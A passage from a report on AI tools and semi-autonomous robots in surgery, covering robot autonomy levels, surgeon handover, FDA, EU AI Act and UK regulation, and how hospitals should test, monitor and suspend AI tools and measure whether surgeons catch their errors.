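The surgeon can compare the overlay with the camera image only where the anatomy is visible. If the overlay shows a nerve or a tunnel hidden inside the bone, the surgeon has to infer its position from how well the visible parts fit. Ligaments are harder still to check, because they move when the joint bends, and the scan may have been taken with the joint straight. The safest time to check the AI's outlines is before the operation, when the surgeon can compare the model with the scan without time pressure.

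### What marketed robots do by themselves

Surgeons still control most surgical robots directly. On the da Vinci, the best-known system, the surgeon moves the camera and instruments from a console. In September 2026 its manufacturer announced European clearance for instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling forces. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that such upgrades do not make the robot an independent operator.

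Some marketed robots carry out parts of an operation by themselves. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation by an FDA official (Agler, 2026), describes Moon Surgical's Maestro, which recognises instruments on video and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in the centre. Other robots cut tissue. The review by Lee and colleagues describes the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the surgeon has completed a treatment map. The TSolution One prepares bone for a knee or hip implant while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.

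Little of this autonomy comes from machine learning. Lee and colleagues found that only two of the 49 robots they studied had machine-learning features according to the FDA, and these features helped with registration, camera control and measurement. Three other manufacturers advertised such features on their websites but did not mention them in their FDA summaries, so hospitals cannot rely on manufacturers' websites to find out what the FDA assessed. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data.

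Reviews disagree about how autonomous these robots are, which partly explains Jacobs's claim that surgery has reached Level 4. Lee and colleagues placed 42 robots at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place most robotic surgery at Level 1, like Lee and colleagues, but they count laser eye surgery and automatic bone milling as Level 4. Lee and colleagues rated a bone-milling robot at Level 3.

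The difference comes from the reviewers' criteria. Gumbs and colleagues ask whether the machine or the surgeon's hand removes the tissue. In the original scale by Yang and colleagues, a Level 4 robot must also make medical decisions, which a robot that mills bone to an approved plan does not do. By that definition, Jacobs's claim is wrong. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review, also reports no Level 4 or 5 device in clinical use.

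A hospital would learn more from knowing a robot's specific function than from knowing its level of autonomy. A camera and a milling tool may both work "autonomously", but a milling tool that drifts can ruin a knee, while a camera that drifts off centre is a nuisance.

### Autonomous gallbladder removal in the laboratory

SRT-H, which Johns Hopkins researchers trained on videos of surgeons, is the best-known robot to have removed gallbladders by itself. According to Nordqvist, its 17 tasks included recognising the anatomy, applying clips and cutting. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders, which were outside a living body, even when the researchers changed its starting position and the appearance of the tissue.

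The result is impressive because the robot handled soft tissue, which changes shape as it is pulled. The robot also seems able to recover from some of its own mistakes. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Medical Brief, its two-level design improved its recovery from poor positions. But eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of about 31%, and tissue on a bench does not bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

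Researchers have since moved to living animals. Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck* describes autonomous surgery that the Chinese company Shanghai MedBot performed on a live pig. The company said that the system was not yet approved for human use and needed more validation.

SRT-H completed all eight procedures without human help, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a surgeon has to take over partway through. Researchers will also have to test that before anyone uses such a robot on patients.

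### Taking over from a robot

Handover is the transfer of control from a robot to a surgeon. Agler lists two risks that make it difficult. The robot may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it, and a surgeon who has been watching rather than operating may lose track of what is happening.

A robot normally warns the surgeon before handing over control, but it can do so only if it detects a problem. A bone-milling robot with a bad registration might follow its plan perfectly in the wrong place and detect nothing unusual. The surgeon therefore has to check a landmark before the robot starts, and watch the bone itself as well as the monitor.

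If the robot detects a problem, it should usually stop without waiting for the surgeon to work out what is wrong. Suppose its cutting tool is moving at 2 millimetres a second and, using the earlier times for overlays, the surgeon needs 3.5 seconds to notice a warning, judge it and react. The tool travels 7 millimetres in that time, compared with at most 0.2 millimetres if the robot stops itself within 0.1 seconds.

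The safe way for a robot to stop depends on the task. A camera can stay still, and a milling tool can stop turning and withdraw. A robot holding a bleeding artery closed should keep holding it. A robot that has pushed a needle halfway through the bowel should neither pull it out nor let go without the surgeon's instruction. "Stop" therefore needs a separate definition for each step of the procedure.

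After the robot stops, the surgeon must establish which step it had reached, what it has cut or clipped, where every instrument is and why it stopped. A screen could list these facts, but the surgeon should confirm them by looking at the patient, since the robot's data may contain the error that caused the problem.

Finally, the surgeon has to finish the operation by hand. The right conventional instruments must be in the room, and the surgeon needs recent practice in using them. If a knee is half-milled, the team must also know whether the manual cutting guides will still fit the remaining bone. Nordqvist notes that the routine steps trainees learn from may be the first that robots take over. Surgeons trained mainly to supervise could then be asked to operate by hand only in the hardest cases, with little practice in doing so.

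Remote surgery adds another difficulty because the surgeon cannot take over by hand if the connection fails. Jacobs describes a surgeon in London who used a robot to remove the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away, with negligible delay. In such operations, someone at the patient's side must be able to finish the surgery and must have followed it closely enough to know where to resume.

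### The FDA's draft guidance and workshop

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before marketing a robotically assisted surgical device. The 50-page document covers topics including delay, system stability, instrument control, visualisation, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). It appears to be the FDA device centre's first formal guidance on these robots, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), although American surgeons have used robots since 1992.

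The FDA's draft guidance applies to robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and those operated from outside the operating room, although the FDA says some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. This boundary could be hard to apply to a bone-milling robot, for example, because a surgeon's supervision would bring it within scope, but the robot also cuts by itself. The final guidance should state which rules apply to autonomous functions performed under supervision.

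Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance, make the draft consistent with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Guidance on surgical robots is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

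The FDA held a public workshop on the excluded robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. The FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) describes the purpose as learning from manufacturers, clinicians and patients to better evaluate benefits and risks. The planned topics included terminology, technical questions and future policy. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems and that autonomous capabilities are developing faster.

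The workshop was a consultation, so manufacturers of autonomous robots still lack specific guidance, which they may need soon. Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a US government research agency, will provide up to $175.3 million over five years to develop autonomous surgical robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

### What a standard for navigation and robots must fix

A navigation display should show the estimated error at the instrument's tip and at the target, as well as the marker error. *Visual display for surgical targeting* describes a display that does this with coloured ellipses, each of which should contain the true position 95% of the time. The ellipses reflect random errors in locating the markers. They would not grow if the skin had slipped or the brain had shifted, so surgeons would still need to check landmarks.

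The acceptable error should depend on the operation. A simple rule is that the 95% error must be smaller than the distance from the planned path to the nearest structure the surgeon must not damage. If an artery is 4 millimetres from the planned path, the wider marker layout in the sinus example would pass, with an error of about 3 millimetres, but the narrower one would fail, with an error of about 6 millimetres.

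The surgeon should touch a landmark near the target before relying on the display, after any movement of the patient or reference, and again before any step that could injure a major vessel or nerve. If the error exceeds the limit, the surgeon should register the patient again or continue without navigation. Manufacturers should also test whether surgeons notice bad alignments. They could shift the registration by known amounts on a plastic model of the head and count how many surgeons detect the error before reaching the target.

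Every system should keep the logs described in the TruDi case, and manufacturers should publish the number of operations performed with each software version. Regulators could then calculate the number of reports per operation. Where possible, the surgeon should be able to switch off the AI features and keep using the basic navigation.

*The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, recommends specifying each automated function's operating conditions, uncertainty, failure modes, handover plan, override rights and accountable supervisor. This list is good because it applies to individual functions rather than the whole robot. A standard should add measurements, including how far an instrument can travel after a stop command and how long surgeons take to regain situational awareness.

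Manufacturers should measure those times with practising surgeons who do not know when the robot will fail. The test should include failures without warning and end only when the surgeon has completed the procedure by hand. If surgeons cannot safely take over during a step, the robot should not perform that step by itself.

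## What regulators require

Surgeons use some AI software that no regulator has reviewed. In the United States, the need for review depends on whether the law counts the software as a medical device. Congress set the criteria in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some decision support software on the assumption that a clinician will review its output.

### The American exemption for decision support

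Software is exempt only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria. The FDA interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
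3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A single blood result counts as medical information, but a continuous series of readings counts as a pattern. The Hypotension Prediction Index analyses the blood pressure waveform, so it fails the first criterion.

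The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and made minor corrections on 29 January. The guidance changes how the agency treats software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options. The 2022 version classed such software as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

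Two of the FDA's examples of software it would not regulate come from surgery. One recommends that a patient with chronic back pain see a spine surgeon, and the other estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant. The FDA would regulate the first if it covered back pain from a recent injury, and the second if it used near real-time measurements to predict death during the operation.

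The other change concerns urgent decisions. In 2022 the FDA counted time pressure against software under the third criterion. It now does so mainly under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Several of the FDA's examples of urgent software still cite both criteria. Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so urgent software is still a device.

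### Where the gallbladder tools fall

The FDA has not ruled on the hypothetical tools in the gallbladder case, but its examples suggest where most of them would fall.

| Tool | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only drafts the clinic note | Probably not a device | It recommends nothing |
| Gallstone detector or 3D model | Device | It analyses a scan |
| Complication risk model that shows its inputs | Exempt, or a device the FDA leaves alone | It uses diagnoses and single blood results, and the decision can wait |
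| The same model showing only "high risk" | Device | The surgeon cannot review the basis |
| Overlay on live video | Device | It analyses images, and the surgeon has only seconds |
| Operative report drafted from dictation | Probably not a device | It rewords what the surgeon said |
| Operative report drafted from video | Unclear | It analyses images, but only to write a record |

Documentation tools are the hardest to classify. In *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), the law firm Covington notes that the guidance does not address most of them. The closest example in the guidance is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a report summary with a diagnostic recommendation. The FDA would not regulate this software unless it also analysed the scan to produce the findings. By the same logic, software that analyses surgical video and writes "critical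 view of safety obtained" seems to be a device, because it produces the finding itself.

### An exemption that assumes review

The fourth criterion largely overlaps with the four conditions for meaningful oversight. To give the clinician information, the FDA recommends that exempt software list its inputs, include a plain-language explanation of how its developers built and tested it, and flag missing data. For time and competence, the FDA's examples describe a user who is "expected to have sufficient time and training", but the manufacturer does not have to show that real users have either. The criterion does not cover the authority to overrule the software.

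The FDA recognises automation bias, but uses it mainly to explain why software used for urgent decisions needs regulation. Clinicians also follow wrong advice when the decision is not urgent, as they did in the experiments with written cases and mammograms. The antidepressant experiment suggested that showing them the basis for the advice does not reliably prevent this.

According to the FDA guidance, developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. A seeded-error test would be a good way to do this, but the FDA does not ask for one. A manufacturer that considers its software exempt can sell it without asking the FDA, so it is possible that nobody outside the company will check whether clinicians can review its recommendations.

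### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots and scribes. The paper is not policy. According to the FDA's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it is not even draft guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. The public had until 19 October to comment.

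The FDA's discussion paper proposes placing each function of a device on a grid. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes the two axes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). One is how independently the software acts, in four steps: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection would rank lower than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself.

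Three surgical tools might be placed as follows. The paper covers only generative AI, but the grid would work for other software too.

| Tool | Independence | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Chart summary before surgery | Gives information | Severe if it omits a blood thinner |
| Chatbot that advises operating now | Directs action | Moderate to severe, depending on the patient |
| Robot that clips and cuts the cystic duct while a surgeon watches | Acts under supervision | Severe if it cuts the main bile duct |

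The grid is a sensible start, but it could underrate the risk of the chart summary, which is the least independent of the three tools but whose omissions are hard to notice. The FDA is already considering whether tools for patients are riskier because patients are less able to judge the output, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency raises similar questions about generalist doctors. The FDA should apply the same reasoning to specialists when an error is hard for anyone to see.

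A tool's position on the grid can also change during use. A surgeon might ask a chatbot what a guideline recommends and end up with an instruction to operate. The FDA would therefore judge realistic conversations as a whole, and a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction count as information.

Before a device goes on sale, the FDA is considering a competency assessment loosely modelled on how clinicians qualify. The manufacturer would first test the finished product on up to ten elements, including clinical knowledge, recognising emergencies, staying within its intended use and giving consistent answers. It would then confirm the results using one or more of five methods:

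- running the device on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care with its outputs hidden, known as shadow deployment
- testing it on actors playing patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- conducting a prospective study

Most of these methods test the device without the clinician who will use it. Shadow deployment, for example, cannot show whether surgeons catch errors, because they never see the output. Automation bias is among the things to test, but only as part of how the device communicates. A prospective study could measure how often surgeons catch errors if designed to, but the FDA does not expect every device to need one.

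The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale tests only one version in one population and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has a commercial interest, but its point about versions is good. Many devices will rely on another company's language model, and an update to that model could change the errors that surgeons need to look for. The weakness is that the first patients would bear the extra risk.

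Under one monitoring proposal, independent clinicians would review a sample of real outputs. It would be more useful if the reviewers also saw what the treating clinician did with each output, because they could then calculate a catch rate from ordinary care.

Formal policy may take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later. The FDA's new discussion paper does not settle which generative tools count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. For now, the FDA is deciding case by case. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that combines a conversational language model with a fixed clinical protocol.

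### Draft guidance on the life of an AI device

The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices is also still a draft, published in January 2025. It covers what manufacturers should submit before sale and how they should manage a device throughout its life. Taylor reports that finalising it is a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI that year.

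Surgeons learn where a version of the software fails, so updates after sale affect their oversight. The FDA can already approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission. If an update makes an overlay more accurate when there is bleeding but less accurate when there is scarring, its average accuracy might rise while surgeons keep looking for errors where the old version made them. The final guidance should ask manufacturers to consider retesting surgeons and the software together after such a change.

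### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

European law has no equivalent exemption for software that a clinician can review. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least a Class IIa device, which needs approval from an outside assessor called a notified body. An AI device that needs this approval is generally also "high-risk" under the AI Act. The complication risk model that might be exempt from FDA regulation would therefore be subject to two sets of rules in Europe. An AI scribe that only drafts notes might not be subject to either set.

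Article 14 of the AI Act covers design. The manufacturer must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
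- stop it safely

For an overlay, oversight measures could include a statement that the developers excluded cases of severe inflammation from testing, and a pedal that hides the display. The manufacturer may build these measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. A hospital must assign oversight to competent people with authority, follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the manufacturer if it may present a risk. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them. Six months is too short for surgery, because a lawsuit over an injured bile duct may begin well after that, and the logs could be the only evidence of what the overlay showed.

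Together, the two articles cover information, competence and authority. Neither sets a minimum review time, but a hospital that gave surgeons no time to check would struggle to argue that it had supported them properly.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028. It left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

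If a manufacturer sells at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties unless it significantly changes the design. An overlay launched in July 2028 could remain on sale for years without complying with Article 14. This rule may discourage manufacturers from fixing a flawed display. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

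One notified body can check a device against both laws in a single procedure. The assessors also need technical standards, which are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Manufacturers therefore have no official European standard for showing that clinicians can oversee a device effectively.

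The overlap between the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation may also shrink. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit some of the AI Act's requirements. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, but it has no article on human oversight. Reducing user error is not equivalent to human oversight, since a surgeon can use an overlay exactly as instructed and still believe a wrong label.

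In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most duties do not apply directly. The European Parliament backed the move, but the July amendments left devices where they were. MedTech Europe, an industry group, now sees the revision of device law as the next chance to make the change. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, Parliament's public health committee kept most of the Commission's proposal. The 2028 date is therefore current law but might never take full effect for surgical AI.

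### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates AI with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. These duties could help reveal tools that injure patients, but only if someone recognises that the tool was involved in the injury.

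Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so the EU's proposed revision matters there. The UK government described the proposal to Parliament in the *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*.

British device law has no counterpart to Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act. NHS England's guidance on AI scribes partly fills this gap, but it applies only in England, and surgeons have no similar guidance for AI overlays used during operations.

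### Proof that clinicians catch errors

The US, the EU and the UK generally don't require a manufacturer to prove that clinicians catch its tool's errors. The US exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians can review the output, the EU will require a design that makes oversight possible, and the UK relies mostly on general device safety rules.

The closest requirement is 21 CFR 892.2070, a US federal regulation that covers one type of device, software that helps clinicians find abnormalities on medical images. The manufacturer must show that the software improves readers' performance. This is much better evidence than the accuracy of the software alone, but it does not establish the catch rate, which is the share of the software's errors that readers catch. Suppose readers are right on 80 of 100 scans without the software, and the software alone is right on 95. Readers who use it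 are right on 90 of those 95 scans and on one of the other five. Their score rises from 80 to 91, although they caught only one of the software's five errors.

Article 14 could eventually require more, because it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". A notified body could reasonably ask for measured catch rates before accepting that oversight is effective, and the missing European standard could specify how to measure them, but the article requires neither.

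The EU also places duties on the hospital, through Article 26 of the AI Act. The FDA regulates manufacturers and has no equivalent, so an American surgeon's time and authority to overrule a tool depend largely on the employer. The EU could lose this advantage if it moves medical devices to a different part of the Act, as proposed. Under the July amendments, the product laws in that part are expected to take over the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which bind manufacturers. Article 26 is not among them, so legislators would have to preserve the hospital's duties separately.

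### Delay and safety

Stricter rules can keep useful tools from patients. According to Amand-Eeckhout's briefing on the EU proposal, *Medical devices* (2026), an official evaluation found that the current European device rules cause unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in access. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, MedTech Europe argues that a separate AI procedure would add no meaningful safety check for cancer-detection software, for example, because device law already requires proof of its clinical validity. Critics similarly argued before the FDA's changes that the 2022 version of its guidance imposed conditions beyond the statute and held back new tools, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

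*Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by Health Action International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, argues that moving devices within the AI Act would leave them "high-risk" in name only. It adds that copying the Act's requirements into device law would not make up for this. The concern is partly justified, because the Act's oversight articles would no longer apply directly. Whether patients lost protection would depend on what legislators wrote into device law instead.

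Delaying approval of a tool that works harms patients. Suppose surgeons in one country remove 100,000 gallbladders a year and injure the bile duct in 0.3% of operations. An overlay that halved the rate would prevent 150 injuries a year, so each month of delay would mean about 12 avoidable injuries. But an overlay that misled surgeons and raised the rate by half would cause 150 injuries a year. Without evidence that overlays reduce these injuries, regulators cannot assume that faster approval would help patients.

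The industry is right that assessing the same facts twice would waste time. But a catch-rate test would not duplicate anything, because neither device law nor the AI Act clearly requires one. It would also be cheap compared with a clinical trial. The Morais experiment needed only still images and a small group of surgeons. A regulator would want a test with more errors and more realistic video, but a manufacturer could still run it while preparing its application.

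## What hospitals must do: approval, training and monitoring

Regulators rarely require proof that clinicians catch a tool's errors, so hospitals have to find out for themselves whether they do. Hospitals also decide which surgeons may use a tool, how much time they have to check its output, and who can switch it off.

Many hospitals let individual departments choose new technology. In the SAGES white paper, Hashimoto and colleagues warn that this may leave nobody with an overview of the AI in use or its risks. They recommend that a governance committee of AI experts, clinicians and patients review every tool. Approved tools would go on a formulary, a list like the one hospitals keep for drugs. A chief health AI officer would vet new tools, monitor existing ones and withdraw those that perform badly. Other staff would check how clinicians use the tools day to day.

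### From request to suspension

Suppose a surgical department asks to use the complication risk model to help decide which patients need an intensive care bed after surgery. No single guideline covers every step that should follow, so the table combines the white paper's recommendations with *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance that the Joint Commission, an accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published in September 2025. The decision-maker listed for each step is this report's suggestion.

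| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Governance committee | A named decision that the tool should improve, and the developer's results in similar patients |
| Local testing | Governance committee, advised by a statistician | Accuracy on the hospital's own past patients |
| Silent running | Chief health AI officer | Accuracy on current patients, with the results hidden from surgeons |
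| Limited release | Head of surgery and the committee | Catch rate, time spent checking and changes in care among a few trained surgeons |
| Monitoring | Chief health AI officer | Outcomes compared with predictions, incident reports and a sample of decisions |
| Suspension | Chief health AI officer or a deputy on duty | A limit set in advance, or a credible report of serious harm |

At the request stage, the Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask how the developer tested the tool, how it looked for bias and whether it will test the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. Hashimoto and colleagues say hospitals should also ask what kinds of errors a tool makes, as well as how many.

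Hospitals need to test an AI tool locally even if a regulator has cleared it, as a radiologist who leads the American College of Radiology's informatics work argues in Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologists look to vet AI tools*. Suppose a hospital runs a model on 2,000 past operations and it predicts 155 complications, close to the 160 that occurred. Among the 200 patients with kidney disease, however, it predicts only 16 complications, while 30 occurred. The committee could exclude these patients from the tool's use, ask the developer for a correction or refuse the tool.

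Silent running can reveal problems that testing on old records misses. A past record contains all of a patient's blood results, but on the day the model calculates the risk, the laboratory may not have returned one of them. Mukherjee, De Simone and Mayol (2026), in *Beyond adoption*, similarly argue that testing should start with local observation and move on to trials at several hospitals.

Limited release gives the hospital its first chance to measure how surgeons respond to the tool. It can run a seeded-error test and check whether surgeons have time to look at the model's inputs. If they open the list of inputs for only one patient in ten, the hospital should find out why before giving the tool to anyone else.

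A hospital has to be able to suspend an AI tool quickly. A surgeon should be free to ignore the tool for any patient, and the officer on duty should be able to turn it off for everyone without waiting for a committee. The committee can then decide whether to restore it. The hospital also needs a substitute, such as an older risk score, because managers will hesitate to suspend a tool if surgeons have nothing to use instead.

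### The evidence behind the recommendations

Hassan, Coert and colleagues (2026), in *Governance Framework for Safe and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*, used a more systematic method than the white paper. They searched the literature up to 2024 and grouped the 80 relevant articles into four themes:

- technical prerequisites and model design
- clinical implementation and human factors
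- ethics, safety and trustworthiness
- bias, fairness and equity

They drew up possible recommendations from these themes and used a modified Delphi process with an expert panel to refine them into a framework of 19 items. In a Delphi study, experts typically rate each item separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then rate it again. The framework covers only decision support, whereas the white paper also covers guidance during operations and autonomous functions.

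Both documents rest on expert opinion. Agreement among a panel shows that the experts found a measure sensible, but not that it reduces harm to patients. This lack of evidence matters little for cheap measures, such as keeping a list of the AI tools in use. It matters more for expensive ones, such as appointing a chief health AI officer, because the money could instead pay for surgeons to spend more time checking outputs. If several hospitals introduced the expensive measures at different times, researchers could compare how often clinicians caught AI errors before and after.

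### Accreditation and certification

The Joint Commission and CHAI's guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, incident reporting, bias and training. It advises hospitals to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with administration or documentation. This is reasonable for scheduling software but risky for AI scribes, because about one in twenty drafts in the Davis pilot had an error that could have caused serious harm. Hospitals should check a tool more often when its errors could cause more harm or are harder to notice.

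In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. Any healthcare organisation can apply, and the certification does not cover individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Days earlier, CHAI had published playbooks with baseline controls for hospitals. More than 100 healthcare organisations helped to develop the playbooks, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026).

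The certificate is evidence that a hospital has processes for managing AI, but not that its surgeons catch the AI's errors. The standards cover governance, data management, bias, safety monitoring and training. A hospital could measure how often surgeons catch errors as part of its monitoring, but it could also be certified even if most of its surgeons accept an overlay's mistakes.

### When complications exceed predictions

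Six months after the risk model's full release, 500 patients have had surgery. Their predicted risks add up to 40 complications, but 58 have occurred. The ratio of observed to expected complications is 58 ÷ 40, or 1.45.

The standard deviation of a count like this is roughly the square root of the expected number. The square root of 40 is 6.32, so 58 complications is (58 − 40) ÷ 6.32, or about 2.8, standard deviations above the expected number. If the predictions were correct, 58 or more complications would occur by chance in about 1 in 225 such periods.

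But a hospital with 20 similar tools, each checked four times a year, would make 80 of these comparisons annually and see a result this extreme by chance about once every three years. If it investigated every result more than two standard deviations above expectation, it would have about two false alarms a year, which seems manageable. It could suspend a tool automatically at three standard deviations.

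The 18 extra complications could have several causes:

- **Patients:** A nearby hospital has closed and its frailer patients now come here, but the model does not measure frailty.
- **Data:** A new record system no longer passes on heart failure diagnoses, so the model assumes that nobody has heart failure.
- **Software:** The supplier has updated the model.
- **Counting:** Staff have started to record minor wound infections as complications.
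- **Care:** The ward has lost nurses, and patients are doing worse.
- **Use:** Surgeons trust low scores too much and monitor those patients less than before.
- **Chance:** Nothing has changed.

If care has got worse, the model is right and patients are in danger. Recalibrating it to match the new complication rate would then make the worse care look normal.

The chief health AI officer should first confirm the 58 complications and compare the model's inputs with the patients' records, then check whether the increase began on the date of an update or is concentrated in one ward or type of operation. Surgeons need a warning in the meantime, because a patient with a predicted risk of 8% may really have a risk of about 12%, above the 10% threshold for an intensive care bed. The head of surgery has to act if care is at fault. If the model is at fault, the hospital should suspend it, have it corrected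 and run it silently again before it returns.

Checking an AI tool's inputs reveals drift faster than tracking outcomes, because complications can take weeks to appear. If the share of patients with recorded heart failure falls from 8% to 1% overnight, for example, someone can investigate the next morning.

Fewer complications than predicted may be a good sign, since surgeons who act on high scores may prevent some of them. But this also makes drift harder to detect, because the ratio of observed to predicted complications could stay near 1 if the model starts to underestimate risk just as care improves.

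### What override rates miss

Hospitals can easily count how often surgeons overrule a tool, but they can learn little from that count alone. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong. One surgeon rejects exactly those 50, while another rejects 50 correct suggestions instead. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first surgeon's catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions rejected, is 100% and the second's is zero.

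The override rate may also barely change when a tool gets much worse. At the rates in the Morais experiment, surgeons would reject 23.9% of suggestions if 5% were wrong. If the share of wrong suggestions doubled to 10%, they would reject 24.8%, an increase that a manager would probably overlook.

To interpret override rates, a reviewer has to judge whether the overrides were right. The reviewer also has to check a sample of accepted suggestions, because these include the errors that surgeons missed.

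### Incident reports

Surgeons will sometimes notice a fault that does not show up in the statistics. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals record AI errors and near misses in their existing system for patient safety events and share them confidentially with an independent organisation. If the AI is a regulated device, the hospital should also report them through the FDA's system.

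In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, added AI errors to its free, confidential reporting network. Its staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision. Another 35% were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output. The survey cannot establish how common errors are, but the share who were unsure suggests that many errors would go unreported because nobody recognises them.

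Voluntary reports, like the TruDi reports, are better for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring how often failures happen, because nobody knows how many times the tools were used.

A useful error report includes the software version, the data the tool received, the output as the surgeon saw it and what the surgeon did next. The hospital should save these automatically when someone files a report, because a later update could make the error impossible to reproduce.

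### Permission to use a tool

Hospitals already use credentialing to decide which surgeons may perform which procedures. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest extending it to specific AI tools, with guidance from surgical societies. They argue that practice with the tool matters less for AI than for a new instrument. Surgeons often cannot examine a model's reasoning, so they need training in the model's known failures and limits.

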